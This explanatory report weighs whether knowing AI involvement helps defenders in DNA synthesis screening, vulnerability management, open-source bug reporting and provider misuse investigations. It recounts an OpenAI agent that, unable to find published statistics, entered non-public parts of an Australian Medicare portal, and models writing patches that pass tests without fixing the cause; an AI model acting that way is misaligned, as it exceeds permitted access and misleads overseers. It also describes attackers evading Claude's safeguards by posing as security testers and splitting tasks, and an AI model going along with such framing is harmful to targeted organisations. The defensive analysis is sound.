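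Laboratories often buy DNA online by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* calls this step a "key choke point" because it is where a digital design becomes physical instructions for making a protein. Unlike the firm that wired Deborah Del Mastro's money, which never heard the fake voice, a DNA supplier sees the whole order before making anything, so it doesn't need to know how the customer came up with the sequence.

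### How a supplier checks an order

Sequence screening combines a check of the DNA with a check of the customer:

1. Software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and flags close matches.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for the order.
3. A trained person reviews the flagged orders. They may clear an order, ask the customer to explain it, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

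Human review is necessary because a match does not prove danger. Harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives, often for routine functions such as copying DNA or processing food. A vaccine laboratory may also have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if an unknown buyer with a new email address ordered it.

The sequence helps a supplier judge what the product could do, and the customer's identity helps it judge what they might do with it. Whether AI designed the sequence is poor evidence of either. If one customer copied a dangerous sequence from a scientific paper and another used an AI tool to design an equivalent, refusing only the second order would not prevent harm, because the first customer would still receive an equally dangerous product.

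### What an AI mark would add

Most people who design proteins with AI are working on things like medicines and industrial enzymes. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders, of which 10 are dangerous. AI designed 300,000 of the orders, including 6 of the dangerous ones, and every AI design carries a perfect mark. Sequence screening catches 9 of the 10 dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These are invented figures, but they show how differently the two signals perform:

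| Orders sent for human review | Number of reviews | Dangerous orders found | Reviews per dangerous order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All AI designs** | 300,000 | 6 | 50,000 |
| **All orders flagged by screening** | About 10,000 | 9 | About 1,100 |

A supplier could also combine the two signals and review only flagged orders that carry the mark. If AI's share of each group stayed the same, this would cut the reviews to about 3,000, but it would release three or four of the nine dangerous orders that the software had flagged. Missing a dangerous order could be catastrophic, while an unnecessary review takes some staff time and delays a customer, so the supplier should review every flagged order, with or without a mark.

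The mark might help reviewers decide which flagged orders to examine first, but only until attackers learned to remove it.

### Predicting what a sequence does

AI matters much more to how screening works. DNA encodes proteins, chains of smaller units that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Two proteins with very different sequences can have similar shapes and do similar jobs. Software that only checks whether a sequence resembles those of known dangers may therefore miss one that differs from them but works the same way. AI design tools make such sequences easier to produce.

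*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) found that screening software missed many AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins, but that updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous ones, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The designs were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked.

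*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test of four updated tools, in which each tool saw only a short piece of a redesigned sequence. Two reliably recognised pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, without further changes. The other two did better after an upgrade. The paper still calls for new approaches, because design tools will keep improving.

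The developers made the software better at recognising dangerous sequences, and it did not need to determine whether AI had designed them. The same improvement should help against an unfamiliar sequence that a skilled person designed by hand. An AI detector for DNA would be less useful, since it would flag AI-designed enzymes and medicines too.

Rules have also been moving toward screening sequences by what they do. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework called for efforts to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a regulated organism. This approach can cover a design that has no natural source.

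Function prediction will be weakest where there are the fewest examples to learn from. Software can learn to recognise a new version of a known toxin by studying the known one, but it would have no such example for a protein that did harm in an entirely new way. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described predicting these future proteins of concern as a significant challenge. Making the software more cautious would produce more false alarms. In the example above, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 3% would add about 20,000 reviews and could catch at most one more dangerous order.

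### Screening rules in the United States, the EU and the UK

The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid synthesis screening in 2010, as voluntary best practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how an executive order by President Biden later made screening a condition of federal funding, and how another order in mid-2025 left those requirements in doubt. Biden's order was about AI, and the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under that order, presenting screening as a way to manage AI's risks.

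On November 5, 2026 the White House replaced that framework. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency
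- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. Except for limited offline use, an approved machine must run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, suppliers mostly attested to their own compliance under the old framework, whereas NIST will now set standards and verify that screening services meet them.

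The duties that NTI and CITI Program describe are the same whether or not AI designed the sequence, so a supplier can follow the rules without asking, even though AI was a large part of the reason for them.

The policy's main weakness is its limited coverage. Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, says that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but thinks the 50-nucleotide threshold leaves a gap. In the same account, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA made from scratch. NIST also has a lot to do quickly, without guaranteed funding.

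Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole American market. NTI wants the final law to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Mentioning AI in this rule makes sense because it would set a standard for the software without treating AI-designed orders differently from others.

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping for nucleic acid synthesis, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The rules would apply to DNA manufacturers rather than AI companies, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want rules that also bind competitors who skip the checks.

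The EU is at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed regulation, describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent". The Commission wants to screen products "with significant potential for misuse", such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, regardless of their origin. Health ministers held their first debate on the regulation in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

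In October 2024, the UK government published voluntary screening guidance that asks suppliers to check both the sequence and the customer. These checks don't depend on whether AI was involved either. British suppliers may feel more pressure from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American conditions on market access could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want American customers.

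Even with wider coverage, some suppliers still wouldn't screen, and an attacker needs only one. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of companies screening both orders and customers. It also calls for policies and disclosures that make it hard for an attacker to tell which companies might let an order through. Customers may still evade screening, but they can't do so just by choosing a different design tool.

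### Marking and logging AI designs

*A Call for Built-in Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Biotechnology*, 2025) proposes building several safeguards into design tools, including watermarks. It cites FoldMark, which hides a code of up to 32 bits in the output of protein models. That allows about 4.3 billion codes, enough to give every user of a tool their own. If a dangerous protein turned up, investigators could read the code and ask the tool's provider which user it belonged to.

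Many biological design tools can be downloaded, so a customer could switch off the mark, as users of Stable Diffusion could, or choose a tool that never adds one.

The mark also has to carry over from the digital design to the physical molecule. AlphaFold, one of the models that FoldMark can mark, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, but a DNA order contains only a sequence of letters. A mark hidden in the fine details of the shape would be lost when the DNA is ordered unless it also affected the sequence. Making the DNA should do less damage, because the supplier tries to reproduce the order exactly. But many different DNA sequences encode the same protein, and laboratories often switch between them for practical reasons, which could erase a mark present only in the DNA.

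Mutations can damage a watermark in a biological sequence. Suppose a 32-bit code occupies 32 positions, and each has a 2% chance of changing before anyone reads it. The whole code would survive about 52% of the time. Repeating parts of the code would help, but only a limited number of positions in a protein can change without affecting how it works. The same limit applies to watermarking text when a sentence can be worded only one way.

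Wang and colleagues do not report testing whether the mark survives synthesis or mutation, and they describe the technologies they propose as "largely conceptual and under-developed". *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) warns that existing built-in safeguards are fragile and that users can get around them with deceptive prompts. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, which doesn't depend on reading a mark. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, and Gavi reports that the model then performed poorly on proteins from those viruses.

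Information kept in a log would not have to survive in the molecule itself. The protein and genome scientists David Baker and George Church proposed storing gene sequences and synthesis data in repositories that people could search only in an emergency. A log at the supplier would be more useful than one at the design tool because it would include sequences designed by hand or with unmarked software, and would record who received the DNA. The American policy's eight-year records could partly serve this purpose, but searching them would be slow if each supplier kept its own.

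### Inferring who engineered an organism

If there is no mark and no log, investigators can look for clues in the sequence itself. Genetic engineers tend to reuse familiar parts and join them in certain ways. Genetic engineering attribution uses these habits to infer who made a sequence, much as a literary scholar might identify an anonymous author by style. It is an origin-based method in a broad sense, but it is used to infer which laboratory did the work, not whether AI helped.

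Ethan Alley and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2020 that their model, given an engineered DNA sequence, picked the laboratory it came from 70% of the time from a list of more than 1,300. A random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time. Entrants in a later public competition improved on earlier models by about ten percentage points.

These results are impressive, but the models were identifying laboratories whose other work was in their training data, and nobody in the sample was trying to hide. A secret weapons programme might have published nothing, and so be missing from that data. If there were only a 50% chance that the culprit was among the laboratories in the data, a model with 70% accuracy on those laboratories would name the right one 35% of the time. A careful attacker could also copy another laboratory's habits to throw suspicion on it.

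AI design tools could make it even harder to trace a biological design to its maker. If hundreds of laboratories use the same tool, some of what looks like one designer's style may come from the tool. Recognising the tool would still be useful, because its provider might have records of who used it, but there would be no such records for an open-weight tool.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence, because a government might abandon a planned attack if it expected to be identified and punished. Even an uncertain method of attribution adds something to that expectation, since the attacker can't be sure the method will fail. Attribution would do little to deter someone who wanted the credit or expected to die. A 70% match would be a poor basis for military retaliation, but a good reason to inspect a laboratory's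 records.

Attribution would be most useful to investigators early in an outbreak of unknown cause. A short list of laboratories could help them find an accidental leak or catch an attacker before a second release. They would still need to confirm any lead with purchase records, witnesses or samples.

### What doctors need to know

People can carry out most of the response to an outbreak without knowing who designed the organism or whether AI helped. Doctors choose a treatment by identifying the organism and finding out which drugs work against it. Vaccine developers need to know which parts of it the immune system can recognise, and health officials deciding whether to recommend masks or isolate patients need to know how it spreads. They can learn all of this from patients and laboratory samples.

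Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or man-made. Screening can't prevent a natural outbreak or an attack that uses no synthetic DNA, but this spending would help with both.

Knowing the source of an outbreak could occasionally change medical decisions. If investigators found the laboratory responsible, its notes might show what its staff had altered and which treatments they had tested, which could save doctors days of work. Repeated releases from the same source would also call for different precautions than ordinary spread between patients. In both cases, the useful information would come from finding the people responsible and their records. A mark showing only that AI had designed the organism would not identify those people or provide their records.

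## Cyberattacks

Most defences against intruders on computer systems work without identifying the attacker, just as a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing who or what designed it. Once a server's owner has fixed a security flaw, neither a person nor an AI agent can use it. But AI has made flaws much easier to find, and software maintainers can't fix them as fast as reports arrive.

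### How an intrusion proceeds

An intruder usually gets into one account or machine, uses it to reach more valuable systems, and then steals, alters or locks what is there. Different defences apply at different stages.

| Stage | Defence | Why it works against a person or an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Entry through a flaw** | Patching, which means installing updates that fix known flaws | The flaw is gone |
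| **Entry with a stolen password** | Strong authentication, such as a physical security key | The intruder doesn't have the key |
| **Wider access** | Limited privileges, so that each account opens only what its owner needs | The stolen account leads to very little |
| **Theft or damage** | Detection of abnormal behaviour | Copying a whole database is unusual, whoever does it |

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw the program used. The hospitals needed that update regardless of who or what had written the program.

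Behaviour-based detection starts from a record of normal activity. If a payroll clerk's account usually opens 40 files a day from one office, software can raise an alert when it opens 4,000 in a night from another country. The alert doesn't depend on whether a thief, a simple script or an AI agent is using the account. Defenders can also use AI for this. In a May 2026 security update, Anthropic described a bank where its Mythos Preview model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls.

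False alarms limit this method, as they limit AI detectors. Suppose an intruder controls one of a company's 10,000 accounts. If the software catches that account and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, staff have about 11 alerts to check. If it wrongly flags 1%, they have about 101 and may start to ignore them. An intruder can also stay close to normal behaviour to avoid being flagged, but then has to steal slowly.

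### Twice as many known flaws

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a standard identifier, called a CVE. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November. Another tracker's count was slightly lower but still about twice its total for 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

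A steady share of a doubled total would mean twice as many exploited flaws. Direct counts of exploitation have risen more slowly:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaws recorded (CVE.ICU)** | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| **Flaws newly known to be exploited (VulnCheck)** | 884 | 495 in the first half |
| **Flaws both disclosed and exploited in the period (Google)** | 127 | 141 by the end of August |
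| **Median time from publication to known exploitation (VulnCheck)** | 120 days | 80 days in the first half |

VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026 is about 12% above the 2025 pace. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's count is about two-thirds above the 2025 pace. The two organisations count different things, but neither count doubled.

Part of the growth in recorded flaws is also administrative. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, notes that more organisations can now issue identifiers, and for that reason it does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The 1.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the average flaw is, but it does show that a company that treats every new flaw as equally urgent will spend nearly all its effort on flaws that nobody attacks.

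The time available to fix dangerous flaws seems to be shrinking. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports the fall from 120 days to 80. It also reports that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication held steady at roughly 200 per half-year. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after an update, which reveals the flaws that remain on computers without the update.

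### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It publishes running totals for that work. Anthropic (2026) gave these for 2 November:

| Step | Number of findings |
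|---|---|
| **Possible flaws that Claude models found** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real by those firms** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review** | 5,087 |
| **Fixed by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows** | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reached a harsher result from the same data. It counted only 217 fixes, based on the status of each finding in Anthropic's public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares those 217 with 4,866 flaws that had been reported to maintainers but were not marked as fixed in the ledger. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

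KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every fix a maintainer has released, while the ledger marks only 217 of those as "fixed". The higher figure is the better estimate of how many flaws maintainers have repaired, and it puts the rate at 12%. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone.

Even the 12% figure understates what maintainers will eventually fix, because nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries had appeared since early September and patches take time. But each step has a backlog. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws, and Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step". It says it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they lack the capacity to report. A released fix also protects people only once they install it.

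Large companies can respond faster than volunteers. According to Anthropic's May update, a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual.

Knowing more about who found each flaw would not help defenders ease any of these bottlenecks. Claude is already publicly known to have found the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Hacktron AI, an AI research agent, is also publicly known to have found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software that was disclosed in February 2026. One group of attackers was exploiting that flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. BeyondTrust's customers were safe if they had closed the flaw by then.

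Knowing that AI found a flaw could still help if such flaws were much less dangerous than others, since defenders could leave them until later. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%. But chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty, and many of these flaws are so recent that attackers have had little time to use them. The BeyondTrust case also shows how much harm could result if defenders delayed fixing a flaw because an AI found it.

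Defenders have better ways to set priorities. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends considering whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and what the business would lose. If a company's software contains 2,000 of the year's flaws, attackers will typically exploit about 28 of them. Fixing 200 at random would fix about three of those, while a list of flaws under attack would include most of them.

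AI can also write patches, which might eventually relieve the shortage. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to fix six complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked one way to exploit a flaw but left another, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may well do better. Maintainers can run the same two checks on any patch, whether AI or a person wrote it.

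### What curl did about AI-written reports

The open-source project curl, whose data transfer tool runs in billions of devices, for years paid bounties to people who reported security flaws. During 2025 it received a growing number of reports produced with AI that described flaws that did not exist, and volunteers had to spend time disproving each one.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, first tried to identify which reports were made with AI. According to LWN, he added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. Three or four did so, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying bounties altogether, to remove what etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* describes as one of the incentives to send in junk. This change applied to everyone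 and did not require judging who had used AI.

A reliable AI detector would not have solved the problem, because some of the AI-assisted reports were good. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

By April, junk reports had almost disappeared, although nearly every report now involved AI. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and that many others identified ordinary bugs. Reporters rarely said which AI tool they had used, and he added that "really, we don't care". Ending the bounty may have helped, but he told etn.se that better tools were the main reason, since many other projects had seen the same change.

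Nearly all security reports now involve AI, so knowing that AI was involved doesn't help tell good reports from bad ones. A rule against AI reports would discard almost every real flaw reported. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) rejected calls for such a rule because ignoring a proven flaw would leave curl's users vulnerable no matter how it was found.

Judging reports by their evidence has worked better, but it hasn't made the work manageable. In November Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that each came with a reproducer, a set of steps or a short program that triggers the fault. By the time of VulnCheck's review, curl had judged 25 of them, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and deciding that the other 19 were not vulnerabilities.

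A reproducer can rule out an invented fault by proving that the program misbehaves, but it can't prove that anyone would come to harm. Stenberg complains of reports in which an AI combined options in a way no real application would. Someone who knows the software still has to decide whether the fault matters, and that takes time.

The volume of reports has kept growing. In one week of October, the project received about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If 15% were real, one or two a day would describe actual vulnerabilities, and the team would still have to read and answer the other eight or nine.

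Since 26 October, curl has had reporters send the most serious reports privately and post the rest in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepts that this unavoidably gives attackers slightly longer to use the minor flaws. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposed code changes, whether or not they used AI. Its one remaining rule about AI is that people should explain problems briefly in their own voice instead of pasting in long AI-generated explanations that take up readers' time.

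### Why a label on malicious code adds little

When a company finds a malicious program on its network, its staff disconnect the affected machines, remove the program, work out how it got in, close that route and replace any passwords it could have read. They would do all of this whether or not AI had written the program.

Labeling programs as AI-written would not help defenders find malicious ones, because so many honest programmers now use AI. Suppose 10,000 new programs arrive on a company's computers, and 10 of them are malicious. Even if AI wrote all 10 and only half of the honest programs, a perfect AI detector would flag about 5,000 programs, and only about one in 500 of those would be malicious.

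The label would also not show whether the code works. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 pieces of code published as exploits, or ways to take advantage of a flaw, for flaws with 2025 identifiers, and found that much of the AI-generated code among them was non-functional or fake. To learn whether an exploit is a threat, a defender has to test it in isolation.

Watermarks are unlikely to identify AI-written code reliably. Code has little room for a watermark outside its comments and freely chosen names, such as those of variables. Attackers often distribute programs already compiled into machine instructions. Compiling discards the comments and can discard most of the names, so the watermark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

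AI weakens one older defence. Antivirus software can recognise a known malicious file by its digital fingerprint, but a model can rewrite the program many times so that each copy has a different fingerprint. Defenders can respond by watching for behaviour that all the copies share, such as locking thousands of files in a minute.

### When speed calls for an automatic response

The company in the earlier example has 11 alerts, one of them real. Wrongly locking an employee's account for an hour causes 1 unit of harm, and a successful theft causes 500. An analyst needs an hour to work out which alert is real.

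| | Wait for the analyst | Lock all 11 accounts at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Intruder needs a day** | 0 | 10 |
| **Intruder needs ten minutes** | 500 | 10 |

Learning that an intruder is an AI could change the right response, because AI agents can work faster than people and on many systems at once. The company should wait if the intruder is slow, but if it is fast, the company should lock every account automatically and apologise to ten employees.

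A company responding to an intrusion needs to know how fast the intruder is moving, and the involvement of AI is only a clue to that. An ordinary script without AI can also move in seconds, and an AI agent can move slowly to avoid notice. The company can measure speed directly from its own records. Knowledge about AI is more useful in advance, when the company decides whether to buy a system that locks accounts automatically. If automated intrusions are becoming common, the purchase makes sense even if nobody can identify the AI in any particular attack.

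Defenders can also exploit the weaknesses of language models. For example, they can leave text on a system that would distract or mislead an AI agent but a human intruder would ignore. They don't have to detect the AI first, because the text does no harm if the intruder is a person.

### Signed identity for AI agents

Websites have a practical reason to recognise AI agents that are not attacking anyone. A shop may welcome an agent that buys shoes for a customer but want to block software that copies its whole catalogue. Both make automated requests, so detecting automation alone does not distinguish them. A program can identify itself by name, but other programs can use the same name. Lists of approved internet addresses go out of date, and many users may share one address.

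Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, replaces the stated name with a signature:

1. The company that operates an agent creates a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website.
2. The agent uses the private key to sign each request it sends. The signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time.
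3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds that company's key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature and can reuse a copied one only until it expires. The site's operator can then set specific rules for the agent, such as a limit on requests per minute, and knows whom to contact if something goes wrong.

This is an origin-based control that honest users want to keep, like the camera signatures described earlier. It passes the timing test, because the site can check the signature before it responds. It is less useful for detecting harm, because a valid signature doesn't show what the user told the agent to do, whether the user had permission to do it, or whether malicious text on another page has since misled the agent. A thief with a stolen password could send a properly signed shopping agent to empty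 the victim's account. The shop still needs to check unusual purchases and ask the customer to confirm them.

A site can learn even less from a missing signature, because unsigned requests come from ordinary people, from harmless programs whose operators haven't adopted the system, and from attackers. Blocking all unsigned requests would turn away most of a site's human visitors. Sites can reserve some services for signed agents, but they have to judge the rest of their traffic by behaviour.

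### Who attacked, and with what tool

When governments know who was behind a cyberattack, they can impose sanctions, bring criminal charges, expel diplomats or warn likely targets, and the prospect of being named may deter some states. This kind of attribution means identifying the people or government that carried out the attack, which is different from identifying the software they used.

Identifying the tool used in a cyberattack may reveal little about who was responsible. WannaCry and NotPetya, which struck six weeks apart in 2017, both spread using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. An investigator who had identified only the exploit would have suspected the wrong country both times.

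Attackers can also plant misleading clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics contained features that seemed to point to North Korean hackers, but in 2020 the US Justice Department charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack. Investigators look for evidence that is harder to fake than code, including payments, rented servers, the choice of targets and secret intelligence.

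AI could make clues in code even less useful for identifying attackers. If criminals and several governments all use the same model, their programs may have similar code, just as DNA designs made with the same tool might resemble each other. AI should have less effect on other evidence, because attackers still have to rent servers and collect the money.

A record of which groups are active can guide policy. VulnCheck found that the number of new flaws linked to named state-sponsored groups fell by 13% in 2025, with more linked to China and fewer to Iran. A diplomat could use those figures to decide where to apply pressure. A count of attacks that used a particular AI model would not help the diplomat decide, because the model's users could be anywhere.

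Identifying the AI model behind a cyberattack helps when it leads to someone who can act. Providers have found AI-run campaigns in their own records and can close the accounts involved. Identification also helps when nobody ordered the attack, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026. Sanctions can't deter an attack like that, so the company that runs the agent has to fix the problem.

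## Tracing misuse back to a model and its user

A company that is hacked can investigate its own network. If the intruder used a commercial AI model, the provider may also know which account the instructions came from, what the model did, and which other organisations the same account was being used to attack. A watermark that doesn't identify the user can't provide any of this information.

### What a provider can see

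Providers can log account details, users' requests, the model's answers and the time of each step. A single request often reveals little about the user's intent, because someone who asks a model to check a server for weaknesses may be a thief or the server's owner.

A long series of requests is easier to interpret than a single request. Suppose a provider's software flags 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of an attacker's. One flag is weak evidence, since honest users vastly outnumber attackers. But if the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags in 200 requests, it will catch about 97% of attackers and investigate only about two in a million ordinary users.

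That calculation treats the flags as independent, which they aren't for a professional security tester, whose requests resemble an attacker's all day. A person therefore has to review the account before the provider bans it. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that lets defenders keep using its models for work that would otherwise look suspicious.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. An attacker's technical skill and range of techniques were weak predictors of how dangerous their use of AI was. The highest-risk users stood out because they used the model inside a victim's network, not just to prepare tools beforehand. The most dangerous user employed about the same number of techniques as dozens of medium-risk users did,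 but had linked them so that the model could carry out a long operation by itself. A filter that judged requests one at a time could easily have missed how the techniques were linked.

### From a flag to a repaired safeguard

A typical case goes through five steps:

1. Software flags a request or a pattern of use.
2. Investigators read the account's activity and look for other accounts that the same people run.
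3. The provider bans the accounts.
4. It warns the organisations under attack and, where appropriate, the authorities.
5. It changes its safeguards to catch similar behaviour sooner.

A ban doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a network, so a victim may need the warning more than the ban. The last step protects people the banned user never targeted. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic updated its detection software. It has also begun to block some requests to its most capable models in real time, including requests to develop ransomware.

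The account holder isn't always the culprit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records would have identified the company rather than the thieves. In such a case, the provider has to cancel the key and tell its owner, then use other evidence, such as internet addresses, to look for the thieves.

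### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Each task looked legitimate by itself, but the sustained activity eventually led to detection.

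Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one phase, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, Claude made several requests a second, far faster than a person could. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The estimate is based on activity Anthropic could observe, and any work the group did without Claude would lower its share.

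Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its detection software and started building systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic could see the whole list of targets, while each organisation could see only the intruder in its own systems. Anthropic's records did not reveal the attacks in time to prevent the first breaches. There were signs that the group had already handed its access to those victims' systems to other teams, so closing its Claude accounts would not have been enough to protect them.

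### Whether bans reduce harm

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether banned attackers give up, return under another name or move to a different model. How much harm bans prevent depends on the answer. Suppose a provider bans 100 attackers who would each have carried out ten more attacks. Twenty give up, and the other 80 switch to another model. If that model is just as good, the bans prevent 200 of the 1,000 attacks. If it is worse, and each of the 80 manages only six attacks, the bans prevent 520. The provider can't control how good the alternative is, and bans will achieve less as open-weight models improve.

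The indirect evidence is mixed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts posing a medium or higher risk rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. Bans did not end the problem, but better detection may explain part of the rise, and no one can know how many attacks would have happened without the bans. By September 2026, the method Anthropic had exposed a year earlier had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that does much of the same coordination.

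Anthropic's 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. More encouragingly, nearly all of it involved the company's less capable models. The only exception was an attempt to copy a stronger model's abilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on its strongest models greatly limit harmful cyber work, so these safeguards may have pushed attackers towards weaker tools. But access to some of those models was restricted for much of the period, and Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects.

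Other providers' reports describe how attackers use AI, but they don't show what happens to attackers after a ban either. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that the attackers it saw were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster. Google has a second source of evidence because it owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions for victims. Google's November 2025 report described malicious programs that queried a language model while running. Providers could learn more by sharing identifying details of banned groups and counting how often the same groups reappear elsewhere.

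### When the agent itself did wrong

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the national health insurance scheme (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

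Emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the news took to travel. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| **12 August** | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
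| **11 September** | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
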